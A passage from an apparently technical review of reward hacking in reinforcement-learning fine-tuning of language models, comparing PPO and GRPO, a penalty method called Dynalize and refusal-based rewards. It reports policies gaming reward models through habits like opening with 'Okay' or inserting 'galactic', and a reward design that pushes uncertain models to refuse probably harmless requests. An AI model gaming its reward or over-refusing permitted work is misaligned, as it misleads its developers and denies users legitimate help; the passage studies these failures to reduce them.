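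PPO's critic is trained on that same record and clipping uses no other information, so the limit applies to PPO too. The limit means that a good result can't be guaranteed, but a method that keeps the policy close to its starting point may still do well if the starting model usually produces honest solutions.

New information does help. Moya and colleagues checked accepted answers for correctness and added an update that made the wrong ones less likely. They removed the part of this update that would have slowed the rise in acceptance. The final model answered 97.2% of test prompts correctly when they checked every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they checked a random quarter of them.

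### Changing the reward instead of the algorithm

Chat and creative writing have no exact standard of correctness, but a language model can look for suspicious patterns in the responses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a method called Dynalize. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and describes an undesirable pattern that the reward model seems to encourage. A second, smaller model checks every new response for the patterns on the current list, and the response loses 0.5 points for each one found. Dynalize removes a pattern from the list when the policy stops producing it.

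The policy was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and the algorithm compared 16 responses per prompt, subtracted the group's mean without dividing by its spread, and used clipping and a KL term. Baldo and colleagues measured quality with outside benchmarks for counselling and creative writing. These were the scores at each run's best point and after 200 steps:

| Task | Reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
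| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties cut the fall after the peak by about 60% in both tasks and raised the peak. Stopping early could have avoided the fall but wouldn't have produced the higher peak. The language model that proposed the penalties also graded the counselling benchmark, which might have favoured Dynalize. However, the final difference was even larger with a different grader, 4.06 against 3.54.

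Without the penalties, over-optimisation and mode collapse occurred together. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In creative writing, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt asked for. Since this algorithm doesn't divide by the group's spread, that division can't have caused the collapse.

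Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the reward model by retraining it once. They combined the original 30,000 comparisons with about 15,000 new ones that targeted the habits they had found, then trained a new policy against the retrained model. The reward model's accuracy on test comparisons hardly changed, and the new policy over-optimised as before, but mostly through different habits. Ono and colleagues had much more success with retraining, but they repeated it throughout the run, so the reward model could be updated as the policy changed.

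The reward also made a large difference in other experiments by Yao and colleagues, all of which used GRPO. Their simplest reward considered only whether the model refused. For a risky request, refusing earned 3 points and answering cost 3. For a harmless one, refusing cost 1.5 and answering earned 1.5. If the chance that a request is risky is $P$, refusing pays better when

$$3P - 1.5(1-P) > -3P + 1.5(1-P)$$

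which is true whenever $P$ exceeds one third. A policy that isn't sure will therefore refuse many requests that are probably harmless.

Yao and colleagues cut the smallest model's rate of reward hacking from 42.6% to 25.5% by adding credit for words from a reference answer and reducing the points for refusing. This drop is about as large as the difference between GRPO and RLOO in the test with the refusal sentence, although the two tests used different data. Also giving points for naming objects in the image raised the rate slightly, to 27.7%, because the model could list objects without using them to answer the question.

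### Why the comparisons are hard to interpret

One algorithm can seem to resist over-optimisation better than another when the two differ only in speed. Suppose both follow the gold curve from the earlier table, but one moves along it faster. At an early checkpoint, the slow policy is at a distance of 2 and the fast one at 5, so the fast one has the higher gold score, 1.39 against 0.92. Later they are at 5 and 12, and the slow one has the higher score, 1.39 against 1.24. Which algorithm looks better therefore depends on when the researcher stops training. PPO's shrinking lead over GRPO in the customer-service experiment might reflect such a difference in speed.

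Comparing policies at equal KL removes much of the problem, but methods can still move the policy the same distance in different directions, as BSPO did. Gao and colleagues also found that PPO moves much further in KL than best-of-n sampling for a similar amount of optimisation. Also plotting gold reward against proxy reward would show whether one method gains more gold reward for the same gain in proxy reward.

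PPO and GRPO runs with the same KL coefficient aren't necessarily comparable, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in each group, which changes the effective strength of its KL penalty from prompt to prompt. PPO has no such adjustment. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the coefficient PPO needed to prevent over-optimisation varied by a factor of 20 when only the reward changed, so comparing the two algorithms at one shared value could favour either.

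PPO also has more settings to get wrong, as Yuan and colleagues' repairs to its critic showed. A badly tuned PPO may fail for reasons unrelated to the reward model, or it may seem to avoid over-optimisation only because it hardly learns. If researchers choose each method's settings by its gold reward, they select the runs that happened to avoid over-optimisation. This can hide differences between the methods that developers would face in practice.

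For a fixed number of responses per step, larger groups mean fewer prompts. Baldo and colleagues used 512 responses per step, 16 for each of 32 prompts, while PPO could use one response for each of 512 prompts. In GRPO, a larger group also gives a better estimate of the average reward, but it increases how large a single advantage can be.

The ranking of algorithms probably depends on the reward error and on the model. Randomly reversed labels, a slight preference for length and a 6-point bonus for one sentence challenge an algorithm in very different ways. In the SignCert-PO experiments, Dr. GRPO collapsed with one language model and did well with another, so a result from a single model is weak evidence of how an algorithm performs in general.

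A cleaner experiment would fix the reward model, the starting policy, the clipping range and the number of responses, and compare advantages computed with a critic, with a group mean, and with a group mean followed by division by the group's standard deviation. Each method would be run at several KL strengths and with several random seeds. The gold-reward curves could show whether PPO reaches a higher peak than GRPO or only reaches the same peak later.
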